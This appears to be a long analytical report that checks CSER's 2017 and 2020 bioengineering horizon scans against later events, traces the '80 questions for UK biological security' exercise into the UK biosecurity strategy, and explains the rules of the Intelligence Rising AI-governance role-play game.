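The verdicts depend on whether a new development of the kind the panel described reached people, farms, the market or the law within the five years. "Partly" means only one part of the issue met this test, or the technology got only as far as a field trial. "Already under way" means the issue had met the test before the panel listed it. One assessor, who knew what had happened, made these judgements informally, so they fall well short of a fair test with blinded judges.

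| List | Issue | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture for biofuels | Partly | A Chinese plant began turning steelworks gas into ethanol in 2018 |
| 2017 | Better photosynthesis in crops | Partly | Successful field trial of modified tobacco, published in 2019 |
| 2017 | New kinds of gene drive | No | Nobody had released one into the wild by the end of 2022 |
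| 2017 | Human genome editing | Yes | Gene-edited twins, announced in November 2018 |
| 2017 | Defence agencies' research in bioengineering | Already under way | Large US military spending in 2014, reported by Wintle and colleagues |
| 2020 | Access to biotechnology through outsourcing | Already under way | Laboratories for hire, described by Wintle and colleagues in 2017 |
| 2020 | Crops for changing climates | Already under way | Drought-tolerant varieties on sale, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* |
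| 2020 | Designing proteins by function | Yes | South Korea approved a vaccine built on a designed protein in 2022 |
| 2020 | Philanthropic influence on research agendas | Cannot be judged | No agreed measure of influence |
| 2020 | Regulation of DNA databases | Yes | Maryland passed a law on police searches of genealogy databases in 2021 |

Three of the ten are clear successes. Counting the partial ones makes five, and counting those already under way makes eight, so the hit rate is 30%, 50% or 80% depending on which are included. I would not put much weight on these figures, since another assessor could easily judge two or three of the ten differently.

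Listing issues that were already under way carried little risk of being wrong. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent $110 million on synthetic biology in 2014, almost 60% of all US funding for the field that year. Including defence research may have been a useful reminder to a minister, but expecting the spending to continue took no foresight.

Philanthropic donors had been giving more to research for a decade, which is easy to establish. The panel worried that these donors might steer biotechnology without a public mandate. That is harder to test, because it requires working out which research would have gone ahead without their money.

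Genome editing is the most striking success on the 2017 list, but events differed from the scenarios the panel discussed, in which wealthy parents or ambitious states gave future generations an advantage. Instead, a single researcher edited the embryos, and he said he wanted to protect the children from HIV. The panel was right that international rules were not ready, but a policy-maker who had prepared for a state programme of enhancement might still have been unprepared for what happened. The same item on the list covered treatments for existing patients. The first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR won approval in Britain in November 2023, a year too late to count.

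The panel did better on gene drives than the "no" in the table suggests. It expected legal use to stay in the laboratory, perhaps with some contained field trials, until society gave permission. The issue it listed was new ways to limit how far a drive could spread. An assessor who read "relevant within five years" as "released within five years" would fault the panel for a prediction it did not make.

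iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, had already made practical use of an early warning about gene drives. Its safety advisers discussed them in September 2015, over a year before CSER's workshop. When a team from Minnesota brought a gene drive project to the competition in 2016, iGEM had no policy on them. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, the earlier discussions allowed it to develop one quickly, because its advisers had already identified the main questions and the people who could help. They were also advising the organisation that had to make the decision, whereas CSER's panel had to hope that a suitable policy-maker would read its list.

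The two photosynthesis issues show how slowly a laboratory result reaches farms. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that South and colleagues (2019) increased photosynthetic efficiency by 17% and plant growth by about 20% in the field trial. The scan's organisers added, without giving a source, that the technology was "now being deployed in several crops". That is plausible if it means researchers were transferring the changes to food crops, but it is not evidence that farmers were growing the modified crops.

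The biofuels issue combined two technologies at very different stages. LanzaTech, a company the 2017 panel mentioned, uses bacteria to ferment waste gases, and the Chinese plant uses this process. Artificial photosynthesis uses solar energy to turn carbon dioxide into fuel, which the panel acknowledged was hard to do at scale. Three years later, the second panel placed a related issue, better carbon capture through engineered metabolism, more than ten years away and called it speculative. Separate entries for the two technologies would have been much easier to date and check.

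### Pandemic technologies, placed too late

Reusable technologies for responding to pandemics came top in the first round of scoring in 2016. The idea was to build systems that could be adapted quickly to each new disease. But the published list put them in its most distant group, more than ten years away.

COVID-19 appeared three years after the workshop. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* noted that many vaccine candidates came from work on other diseases, such as influenza, SARS and Ebola. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The 2017 list will not be ten years old until late 2027.

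The authors put issues in the last group if they would affect society indirectly, through platforms, markets, ownership or infrastructure. The late date therefore doesn't mean they thought the technology was far off. This may be a sensible way to classify issues, but "more than 10 years" is a poor label for the group. A minister with money for the next five years would naturally look at the nearest group first and might never get to the issue the panel scored highest.

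The date is also misleading because the value of such a technology depends on when a pandemic strikes, which nobody could have known. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic was 2% a year. The chance of at least one within ten years would then be:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

The 2% is invented, but even a much lower figure would have been a good reason to start early, because the technology takes years to develop. For such issues, the panel could have given the date by which preparation should begin rather than the date when the issue would be most relevant.

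The panel also failed to pick the technologies that mattered most. Its examples were standard components for influenza vaccines and the production of antibodies in plants. It did not mention messenger RNA, which the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine uses to make the body's cells produce a viral protein. This is a smaller failing, since the entry was meant to promote adaptable systems in general, and a funder who took the advice could have supported several of them.

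The panel rightly warned that new technology would not be enough if people lacked basic healthcare, and that governments needed to deal with the political and economic barriers to distribution. In 2021, rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccine supply while many poor countries waited.

The second panel met on 9 October 2019, less than three months before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. Its final list includes edible vaccines and distributed drug manufacturing but no general issue on pandemic response, possibly because the subject was no longer new. If so, the preference for novelty had an unfortunate effect, since listing an issue once does not make it less important. The organisers could avoid this by publishing a short update on old issues with each new list, similar to the one the conservation panel publishes after ten years.

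### Pig organs, in patients within two years

The second panel put replacement organs from pigs more than ten years away, after 2030. Researchers had recently used gene editing to inactivate dormant viruses in pig DNA, which were one of the main obstacles to safe transplants. The panel thought two large questions remained: whether the human immune system would tolerate the organs, and how long they would last.

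On 7 January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into David Bennett, who was dying of heart disease. He lived for two months. Doctors later found a pig virus in the heart, though not the kind the panel had discussed. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient, Richard Slayman, who also died about two months later. By February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a clinical trial of pig kidneys.

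The panel did not say whether its date was for the first operations or for routine treatment. The date was off by at least eight years for the first operations, but it may yet prove right for routine treatment, because only a small number of patients have received these organs and the panel's two questions are still open.

The earlier date is more useful to a policy-maker. The panel wanted people to consider the ethics of using animals, the cost of the organs and who would have access to them before companies developed the organs commercially. Hospitals and regulators had to face at least the ethical questions in 2022, when they had to decide on the first patient's case.

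Taken together, the two lists also implied the wrong order for transplant technologies. The 2017 list put 3D-printed body parts five to ten years away, and the 2020 list put pig organs more than ten years away, but pig hearts and kidneys reached patients before any printed heart or kidney did. The panels had different members, so nobody necessarily held both views, but someone using both lists to plan transplant policy would have prepared for printed organs before pig organs.

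Medical issues generally seem to have moved faster than the lists suggested, and issues involving farms or wild land more slowly. A likely reason is that regulators can allow an experimental operation on one dying patient, whereas gene drives and modified crops affect people who never agreed to the experiment. The second panel recognised the difficulty of moving from laboratory to field but did not adjust its dates for it. With so few cases, the difference in speed between medical and field issues could easily be a coincidence.

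### Protein design, placed about right

What a protein does depends heavily on its shape. In 2019, designing a new protein for a given task was still slow and laborious. The second panel thought machine learning might change this within five years, because programs were getting much better at predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

Just over a year after the workshop, the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold could predict many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, discusses the 2021 version alongside AI models that assess the likely effects of genetic mutations. In October 2024, two of AlphaFold's developers shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. The South Korean vaccine in the table uses a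 protein particle designed at Baker's institute.

This is the best-timed of the three cases, though the panel was following a trend that was already strong. An earlier version of AlphaFold had won an international contest in December 2018, and the panel cited two papers from 2019 on using machine learning to predict protein structures. The panel still deserves credit, because few ministers in 2020 would have known about the trend or what it might lead to.

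The panel's more ambitious hopes have not come true. It suggested that scientists might design a catalyst for any organic reaction, or a treatment to stimulate or suppress any malfunctioning tissue. Predicting the shape of an existing protein is a different problem from designing a new one that works, so AlphaFold's success alone would not have justified the "yes" in the table.

The panel also said that the risk of deliberate misuse would grow with the field. In March 2024, over 90 scientists signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The scan's organisers hoped to encourage this kind of response, though nothing suggests that the scan prompted it.

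### Two issues from the middle of the 2017 list

The five-to-ten-year group on the 2017 list runs until 2027, so it can't be fully checked yet. But two of its issues have already had clear outcomes.

The first panel noted that researchers could increasingly use genetic information from online databases without handling the organism it came from. International rules on sharing the benefits applied mainly to physical samples. If countries extended the rules to digital sequences, the effect on bioengineering would be large. In December 2022, governments agreed to create a separate system for sharing the benefits of digital sequences, and a fund to receive contributions from companies opened in February 2025. The issue suited a scan well because it was specific, technical and easy for outsiders to overlook. The panel noticed it when diplomats were only starting to set up an expert group.

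Vaccines made in plants fared less well. Wintle and colleagues described how the Canadian company Medicago had met a challenge to make 10 million doses of influenza vaccine in a month. Canada approved Medicago's plant-based COVID-19 vaccine in February 2022, well within the panel's period. A year later, Medicago's owner announced that it was closing the company. An assessor in 2026 might reasonably call this issue a disappointment, though it would have counted as a success in 2022.

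### Mirror life and the missing long list

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade natural defences and severely harm people, animals and plants. They thought the ability to make such bacteria was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

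Official bodies responded quickly. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, the UK Government Office for Science held an expert meeting in January 2025, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser. A briefing for the US Congress by Todd Kuiken, who had sat on both of CSER's bioengineering panels, appeared the same month. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. The response was not unanimous. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on two symposia in Japan where participants debated whether anyone could make mirror cells and how to balance the risks against the benefits. They favoured evidence-based rules developed through open discussion with the public.

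Mirror life is on neither of the final bioengineering lists, but the panels may have considered it and voted it down. Readers can check this for the 2020 list, because *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* comes with score sheets for the issues on the long list. The scores published for the 2017 list cover only the final 20 issues. The 2017 panel excluded xenobiology, which may or may not have included mirror cells.

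The idea was available to both panels. John Bohannon had written about the possible dangers of mirror cells in *Wired* in 2010. The organisers of the second scan thank George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, for his part in submitting issues, and he later co-signed the warning in *Science*. Someone within reach of the panel had therefore probably heard of mirror life. If it is absent from the 83 issues, people may have thought it too remote to be worth one of their two to five submissions.

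The 2017 list includes a related danger. To make a microbe safer, scientists can alter its genetic code so that it exchanges less genetic material with natural organisms. The first panel pointed out that the same isolation could make the microbe a strong competitor in the wild if nobody controlled it. Mirror life raises a more extreme version of this concern, though readers of the 2017 list would have had to make that connection themselves.

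The omission probably did limited harm, because the 2024 warning still came long before anyone could build a mirror cell. The second panel discussed each shortlisted issue for about ten minutes, while the *Science* article came with a technical report of about 300 pages on mirror life alone. The scan's ten minutes might have been enough to decide that mirror life deserved such a study, but not to persuade governments that the danger was real.

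The amount of evidence anyone can demand is also limited. According to the notes from the British meeting, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". A panel that waits for good evidence before calling such a danger plausible may have to wait until it is too late.

### How far the lists anticipated AI

The lists anticipated much about AI. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues expected that in five to ten years AI software would design and analyse experiments, with technicians or robots following its instructions in the laboratory. The 2020 list covers machine learning in protein design, drug discovery and the study of human genomes.

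Neither final list includes general-purpose AI systems that can explain biology to anyone who asks. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that such systems might soon make biological attacks possible for many more people. The first panel had left out the broader danger of a small malicious group because they considered it too familiar. AI could have been the specific new development that made this danger worth listing, but in 2019 few people expected language models to improve so fast.

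The second scan's organisers suggested that a future exercise should study bioengineering together with AI. Haynes Agoro (2025), in *Signals and sensemaking*, has since named AI in engineering biology as one of three main themes in that year's scanning at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. CSER's organisers had planned a third bioengineering scan for 2023. Its panel would have met a few months after the release of ChatGPT and could hardly have overlooked it.

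## Eighty questions on UK biological security and their use by government

The reviewers of CSER's first bioengineering scan asked which of its authors represented the people who were supposed to act on it. Organisers of foresight exercises usually hope that someone with a budget or political power will notice the results, so the reviewers thought demand for the results mattered at least as much as supply. They added that even the US Office of Technology Assessment and the former Danish Technology Board, which had direct links to government, had struggled to achieve much with such studies.

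Wintle and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left out policy-makers to keep the panel small and limit it to people at the exploratory end of research. They said government representatives could join a follow-up exercise and pick out the issues they could act on. One method they suggested was back-casting, in which participants start from a future they want and work out the steps to reach it.

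Nobody on the panel represented its users, which remains a weakness even though there is a reasonable case for doing things in this order. Officials might have steered the panel towards whatever their ministers were already working on.

### How the participants chose the questions

In 2019 CSER ran a different kind of exercise with BioRISC, a biosecurity research initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. It involved officials from the start and produced a list of research questions. The UK government had published its first biological security strategy the year before, covering natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, point out that the strategy called for a strong science base without identifying the research it needed.

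A panel of six invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part. They came from 12 universities, five government agencies and five other institutes, and included one business representative and one parliamentarian. The agencies included the environment department, the Foreign Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Policy-makers could judge whether a question was relevant to their work, and researchers could say whether somebody had already answered it.

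Each participant submitted between 5 and 25 questions after asking colleagues for ideas. The participants consulted another 168 people, 60 of whom contributed questions of their own. Each question had to have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements and that researchers could realistically find. The organisers merged overlapping questions, which left 450 in six categories.

The participants then voted anonymously for the best 10% of questions in any category they knew enough about. Only 32 of them voted. Seven voted in one category and eight in all six, and the total across all categories was 103 ballots, or about 17 per category. The categories were roughly equal in size, so each had about 75 questions and each ballot contained seven or eight votes:

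17 ballots × 7.5 votes ÷ 75 questions = 1.7 votes per question

With so few votes per question, one more supporter could move a question far up the ranking. The eight people who voted in every category made up a quarter of the voters but cast 48 of the 103 ballots. They presumably felt qualified to judge subjects ranging from invasive plants to biological weapons.

The votes were only a starting point for a workshop in Cambridge on 17 July 2019, which 35 of the participants attended. In small groups and then larger ones, they reworded questions, dropped some and sorted the rest into gold, silver and bronze. They had 173 left at the start of the final session: 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze. They then used majority votes to demote 11 of the gold questions and promote 11 others. Earlier that day, they had tried to reach a consensus on each question in open discussion. The bioengineering panels,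 by contrast, had scored issues privately after their discussions.

The final 80 questions included 18 on disease threats, 17 on governance and policy, 15 on invasive species, 13 on preventing misuse, 11 on communication and behaviour, and 6 on bioengineering.

Kemp and colleagues are confident that a comparably diverse group would produce a similar list, but they give no figures on how much the participants agreed. They acknowledge that nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, and that the organisers did nothing specific to find neglected questions about unlikely but severe events. They suggest using devil's advocates in future, as the second bioengineering scan did that October.

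### How a question differs from an issue

A research question can be about a familiar subject as long as it is unanswered, unlike an issue in a horizon scan, which should be new to the panel. Antibiotic resistance would be far too familiar for a scan, but it could still be included in this list because the participants thought nobody had adequately established what would happen if efforts to contain it failed, or which measures would work best.

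The two kinds of list also have different uses. Someone who reads about an unfamiliar issue still has to decide what to do about it, whereas a research funder can turn a good question into a call for proposals. A question is also easier to follow up, by checking whether anyone has answered it and whether anyone has used the answer. These three show how the list works in practice:

- If the UK had to quarantine people, how could it do so effectively, and what would best achieve compliance?
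- How successful has horizon scanning been in predicting and managing invasive species?
- What counts as dual-use research in the UK, how do we determine it, and who decides?

The quarantine question was well chosen. In March 2020, eight months after the workshop, the government ordered most people in the UK to stay at home. But the journal did not publish the list until January 2021, so the question could have helped early in the pandemic only if officials remembered it from the workshop, and they would still have needed to answer it. The choice of diseases was not as good. Four questions are about influenza and none are about coronaviruses, though one is about how to protect against diseases that are still unknown.

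Researchers have since answered part of the second question by checking how many of the species on Britain's 2013 list had arrived by the end of 2022. The 80 questions should not be credited with prompting this check, because Helen Roy, who helped to choose them, was also the lead author of the paper on the 2013 scan and had good reason to want the check anyway.

The dual-use question seems to break the exercise's own rules. Researchers could study who currently decides what counts as dual-use research, but who should decide is a value judgement. Other questions, such as how to manage "information hazards" (knowledge that could enable harm), are too broad to help a funder much. Kemp and colleagues say the facilitators knew of the usual preference for broad questions and tried to get a mixture of broad and specific ones.

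### The evidence to the Cabinet Office

Luke Kemp, who led the exercise, thought the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the 2018 strategy. He noted in *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021) that the UK had ranked second in the world for health security the year before the pandemic, partly because of that strategy, and said improvements were clearly needed.

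In February 2022, the Cabinet Office asked for evidence to help it revise the UK's biological security strategy. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) replied in March, on behalf of researchers at CSER, BioRISC and three other universities, with *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security*. Their main proposal was a national body to coordinate biological security, with academics, industry and civil society taking part. It would run regular horizon scans, assess new technologies and improve the teaching of biosecurity. They cite the 80 questions to show how many issues policy-makers face, but do not ask the government to answer any particular one.

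CSER published a second submission to the same call. *Submission of Evidence for the Biological Security Strategy Call for Evidence* (Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland, 2022) addressed the threats facing the UK and how the government should set its priorities.

The UK Government published its new strategy in June 2023. The table compares the requests of Hobson and colleagues with the commitments in that strategy, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), and with the government's latest progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

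| Request in March 2022 | Commitment in June 2023 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national coordinating body that includes academics and civil society | A Cabinet Office coordination unit, a dedicated minister, and a Leadership Council to work with the life sciences and biotechnology sectors | Senior governance and advisory groups meeting; over £1.83 billion announced for a network of biosecurity centres |
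| Regular horizon scanning with outside experts | A "Biothreats Radar" to monitor threats in real time, and work on foresight | Radar in use by 14 departments and agencies; a panel of outside experts to inform horizon scanning |
| More biosecurity and bioethics education for scientists and policy-makers | A public communications campaign and a roadmap for specialist skills | Early planning for doctoral training; a planned NATO course for non-specialists |
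| A review of the 2018 strategy by academics and civil society | Regular reports to Parliament by the minister | Progress reports by the government itself in 2025 and 2026 |
| Closer links between biosecurity, climate change and the environment | One strategy for risks to people, animals, plants and the environment | Joint monitoring of human, animal and environmental health |

After the change of government, McFadden (2024), then the minister responsible, told Parliament that Labour had also adopted the strategy. Ministers had promised Parliament annual updates, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*, but the first full progress report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), took two years to appear.

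### Influence or resemblance

CSER seems to have got much of what it wanted, though several of these ideas were in circulation before Hobson and colleagues wrote. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended a national centre for biosecurity, and the government turned it down a few months later. Hobson and colleagues credit both the committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that made a similar proposal in 2021.

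Other ideas were already government policy. The Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) has sections on the science base and on the role of industry and academia. In its call for evidence, *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), the Cabinet Office said it would improve its ability to anticipate threats through better surveillance.

CSER was also one of many respondents to the Cabinet Office, which received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, according to its summary, the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022). Of the respondents, 31% supported a single role or body with responsibility for all biological threats and 54% skipped the question, so about two-thirds of those who answered were in favour. Respondents also called for more regular horizon scanning and better training. The Cabinet Office said it was sharing material from the responses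 with its policy teams, but the summary does not name any respondents.

If Hobson and colleagues had strongly influenced the strategy, we might expect it to include some of the things that few others were asking for. They say they put more emphasis than earlier proposals on assessing new technologies and involving people outside government. They also outlined a five-part coordinating body, which included expert groups on emerging technologies and an office for outreach.

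The match is weaker on these points. The coordination unit is part of the Cabinet Office, and the government set up the Leadership Council to work with industry, not with wider civil society. The Biothreats Radar combines government data with public information to track outbreaks, and officials used it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak, but it does not search for technologies that might matter in ten years. The panel of outside experts on responsible innovation is closer to what Hobson and colleagues wanted, since the government uses it to inform horizon scanning.

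The UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes the centres as an investment in scientific capability. The money is for sites such as the animal health laboratories at Weybridge and the defence laboratories at Porton Down. Despite the similar name, the centres are not a substitute for the national coordinating centre that the government had rejected.

There is good evidence that officials helped choose the 80 questions and that CSER's researchers sent their advice to the Cabinet Office. There is much less evidence that the questions or the advice changed the strategy. The submission may have had some effect, perhaps by increasing support for an already popular proposal, but we can't tell from the published documents. Drafts of the strategy from before and after the call closed in April 2022 would be more useful, as would an official's account of where a particular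 commitment came from.

### Uses in Antarctic research and at a British funder

The organisers of these exercises usually cite one on Antarctic research as evidence that such exercises are useful. In 2014 Kennicutt and colleagues published the research priorities from that exercise. They then worked out what technology, transport, buildings and international cooperation the research would need. Wintle and colleagues say national research programmes have since used this work to guide their investments. Kemp and colleagues go further and claim "a significant impact on policy, research practice and funding".

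This is better evidence than a resemblance because it includes a use and a type of user. But Kemp and colleagues' source for the impact is an article by Kennicutt, who led the exercise. Wintle and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the US National Academies. The report came out a year before Kennicutt and colleagues published their analysis of what the research would require, so it is more likely to have drawn on the original priorities.

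Like the 80-questions exercise, the Antarctic exercise produced research questions, so its success is weak evidence about whether lists of emerging issues get used. Its circumstances were also unusually favourable, because Antarctic research depends on ships and bases that national programmes have to plan years ahead. The likely users were therefore easy to identify and needed a list of priorities. UK biological security, by contrast, involves many departments, most of which have more urgent things to do than commission research.

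In the other example, which concerns a list of issues, Wintle and colleagues say that the Natural Environment Research Council, a public funder of environmental science in the UK, has drawn on the annual conservation scans in its strategic planning. This is plausible, since the scans are meant for readers such as funders looking for new topics. However, the only source they cite for this is one of the scans, not any of the council's planning documents.

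## How Intelligence Rising is played

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies through ten years or more of AI development, while a facilitator decides the consequences of their actions. Players see how their rivals respond to a new technology, which someone reading a horizon scan would have to imagine.

The game is about what its designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wants the game to make such AI and its dangers "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business. The Centre also wants to teach players some of the research on governing AI and to study how they think about the subject. The first aim is partly persuasion. The game provides no evidence of how likely radically transformative AI is, because the designers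 wrote it into the game, but a player may still come away convinced that it is likely.

### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of FHI tried out the first version of Intelligence Rising with Shahar Avin of CSER in July 2017, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). Over the next two years Avin developed it at CSER with James Fox, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who wrote his doctoral thesis on forecasting transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that the three had by then held over 30 events, each for between 3 and 70 people.

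In these early games, players could take almost any role, from defence minister to campaigner, and try anything they could think of. The designers asked them to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. This is sensible because a game in which players always did the most likely thing would be less eventful than reality.

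In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

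Games this varied were hard to compare, and they depended heavily on what the facilitator knew. In late summer 2019, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher spent five days at FHI with Eran Dror, Anders Sandberg and others, turning the exercise into a tabletop game with fixed teams and rules. They held a second workshop in February 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic then forced the game online, and in April they began testing a version that used Google Slides for the board and Discord for conversation. Lara Mani, Markus Salmela, Eran Aviram and Craig Chirouaki-Lewin joined the project, adding expertise in risk communication and game design.

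The online version had simpler technology rules and, for the first time, formal conditions for winning and losing. Face-to-face games resumed in 2022, with players using the same digital materials on laptops or phones. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent research into governing the most advanced AI. The name suggests that governments can work towards stronger policies in steps, as companies do with more advanced technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave games with the policy tree out of their analysis of 43 games, so their findings are about an older version than the current one.

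### Who runs it and who plays

Besides the online and tabletop versions, CSER lists an educational board game and two free-form versions, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that the game typically had four teams, which played governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. It took four to five hours. A three-hour version exists, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten the game had not worked. He preferred to play in person because online players tended to lose interest or answer their emails.

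Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that oversees the game, does not appear to have published a list of the groups that played in 2025 or 2026. The latest breakdown is for the 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups:

| Type of group | Games |
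|---|---|
| Think tanks and charities | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Twenty-one of the 43 games were in the UK, seven were in the US and eight were entirely online. No category covers government, though the three games classed as "other" may have included officials. This is a notable gap for a game about decisions that presidents might have to make. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to run it in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration.

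In 2026 the charity also took part in a session at a London festival with people from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*. They presented a different game, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in scientific research.

### What a team can do

A briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, sets out the basic rules. The four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Most teams have two or three members. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, each state had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Members of the same team could therefore disagree about what to do.

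Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams can negotiate with one another, but each then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes how the world has changed.

Each team takes two policy actions a round. These are open-ended, so a government could propose a treaty, blockade a port or break up a company. At least one must be public, but the other can be secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. A president who uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety until the next round, two years later.

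Each team has four scores that affect which actions it can take and that change as a result of those actions. Hard power is military force, soft power is influence over opinion and events, and cyber power is the ability to hack others or defend against hacking. The fourth is its budget, which the team can use to hire people or strengthen its powers.

Separately from its policy actions, a team allocates its AI "talent", meaning its researchers. They work through a technology tree, in which a team has to develop earlier technologies before it can attempt later ones. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The briefing gives three examples from the first level of the language lane:

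| Card | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| General Language Model | Research paper | +1 talent |
| Prompt Continuation | Product | +1 budget |
| Automated Propaganda | Capability | +1 soft power |

Early success makes later success easier, because a team can use the researchers or money it gains to do more research. At the fourth level, teams can attempt radically transformative AI, either as AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or as comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of more specialised systems that together can do as much.

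Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each researcher on a project, and the briefing counts a 5 or 6 as a success. If one success is enough, the chance that a project with n researchers succeeds is:

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

A project's chance of success is 33% with one researcher, 56% with two and 80% with four. A team with four researchers would average 0.8 successes by putting them all on one project, or 1.33 by putting one on each of four projects. Spreading them out brings more rewards overall, but a team racing for a particular technology would do better to concentrate them.

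### Concerns, stability and the end of the game

Some AI applications create a "concern", a harmful side effect that the designers defined in advance and that players can use actions to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with, unless governments regulate or plan early. Because the designers built this pattern into the game, seeing it during play is not independent evidence about how real governments behave.

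Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, give some further rules. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10. The United States holds an election every two rounds, which fits the real four-year cycle, so a treaty may outlast the president who signed it. A game can end in four ways:

| Result | Condition |
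|---|---|
| One team wins | One of its four scores is 3 points higher than the next highest team's, and stays that way for a full round |
| One team wins | It safely develops AGI or CAIS |
| Everyone loses | Global stability falls to 0 |
| Everyone loses | A team develops AGI or CAIS without adequate safety measures |

The first condition gives the other teams a round to respond. If China has 7 points of cyber power and the next team has 4, the other three can stop China from winning by weakening it or by raising one of their own scores to 5. This may be easiest if they work together.

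The second and fourth conditions make developing radically transformative AI a gamble, because a separate roll decides whether it is safe. Suppose Alphabet puts four researchers on AGI, which gives it an 80% chance of building the system, and that the system would have a 60% chance of being safe. The possible results are:

Alphabet wins = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%  
Everyone loses = 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%  
The game goes on = 20%

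These conditions do not include a shared victory. A player who cares only about winning and expects a rival to win in the next round has nothing to lose by taking this gamble. A real chief executive would presumably rather lose to a competitor than risk a global catastrophe. The ending may therefore depend on whether the player tries to win or acts as that executive would.

### One turn, as an illustration

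The following turn is invented. It takes place in the second round, and all four teams can use the General Language Model because Alphabet published it in the first.

| Team | First action (public) | Second action | AI research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposes that it and China inspect each other's largest AI projects | Public: funds AI safety research | 2 researchers on AI that learns by trial and error | Both actions succeed; the research fails |
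| China | Promises to support inspections | Secret: hacks Alphabet to copy its research | 3 researchers on a better language model | The hack succeeds; the research fails |
| Alphabet | Lobbies Congress against inspections | Public: recruits researchers from universities | 4 researchers on Prompt Continuation | The lobbying fails; +1 talent and +1 budget |
| Tencent | Builds data centres in Africa | Public: tries to hire Alphabet's researchers | 2 researchers on Automated Propaganda | The data centres succeed; the hiring fails; +1 soft power and a concern about disinformation |

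China rolls three dice for the hack and gets a 1, a 3 and a 5. The facilitator decides that a single success means China copies the research but leaves traces. She tells the Chinese team privately that the hack has worked, and tells Alphabet that somebody has broken into its systems. The Americans do not yet know that China was stealing from Alphabet while promising to support inspections.

The facilitator also rules that Tencent's new tool has spread and is flooding the American election campaign with false stories. Global stability falls from 7 to 6. She rolls a die for the election, and the president loses to a candidate who has promised to bring American companies back under control.

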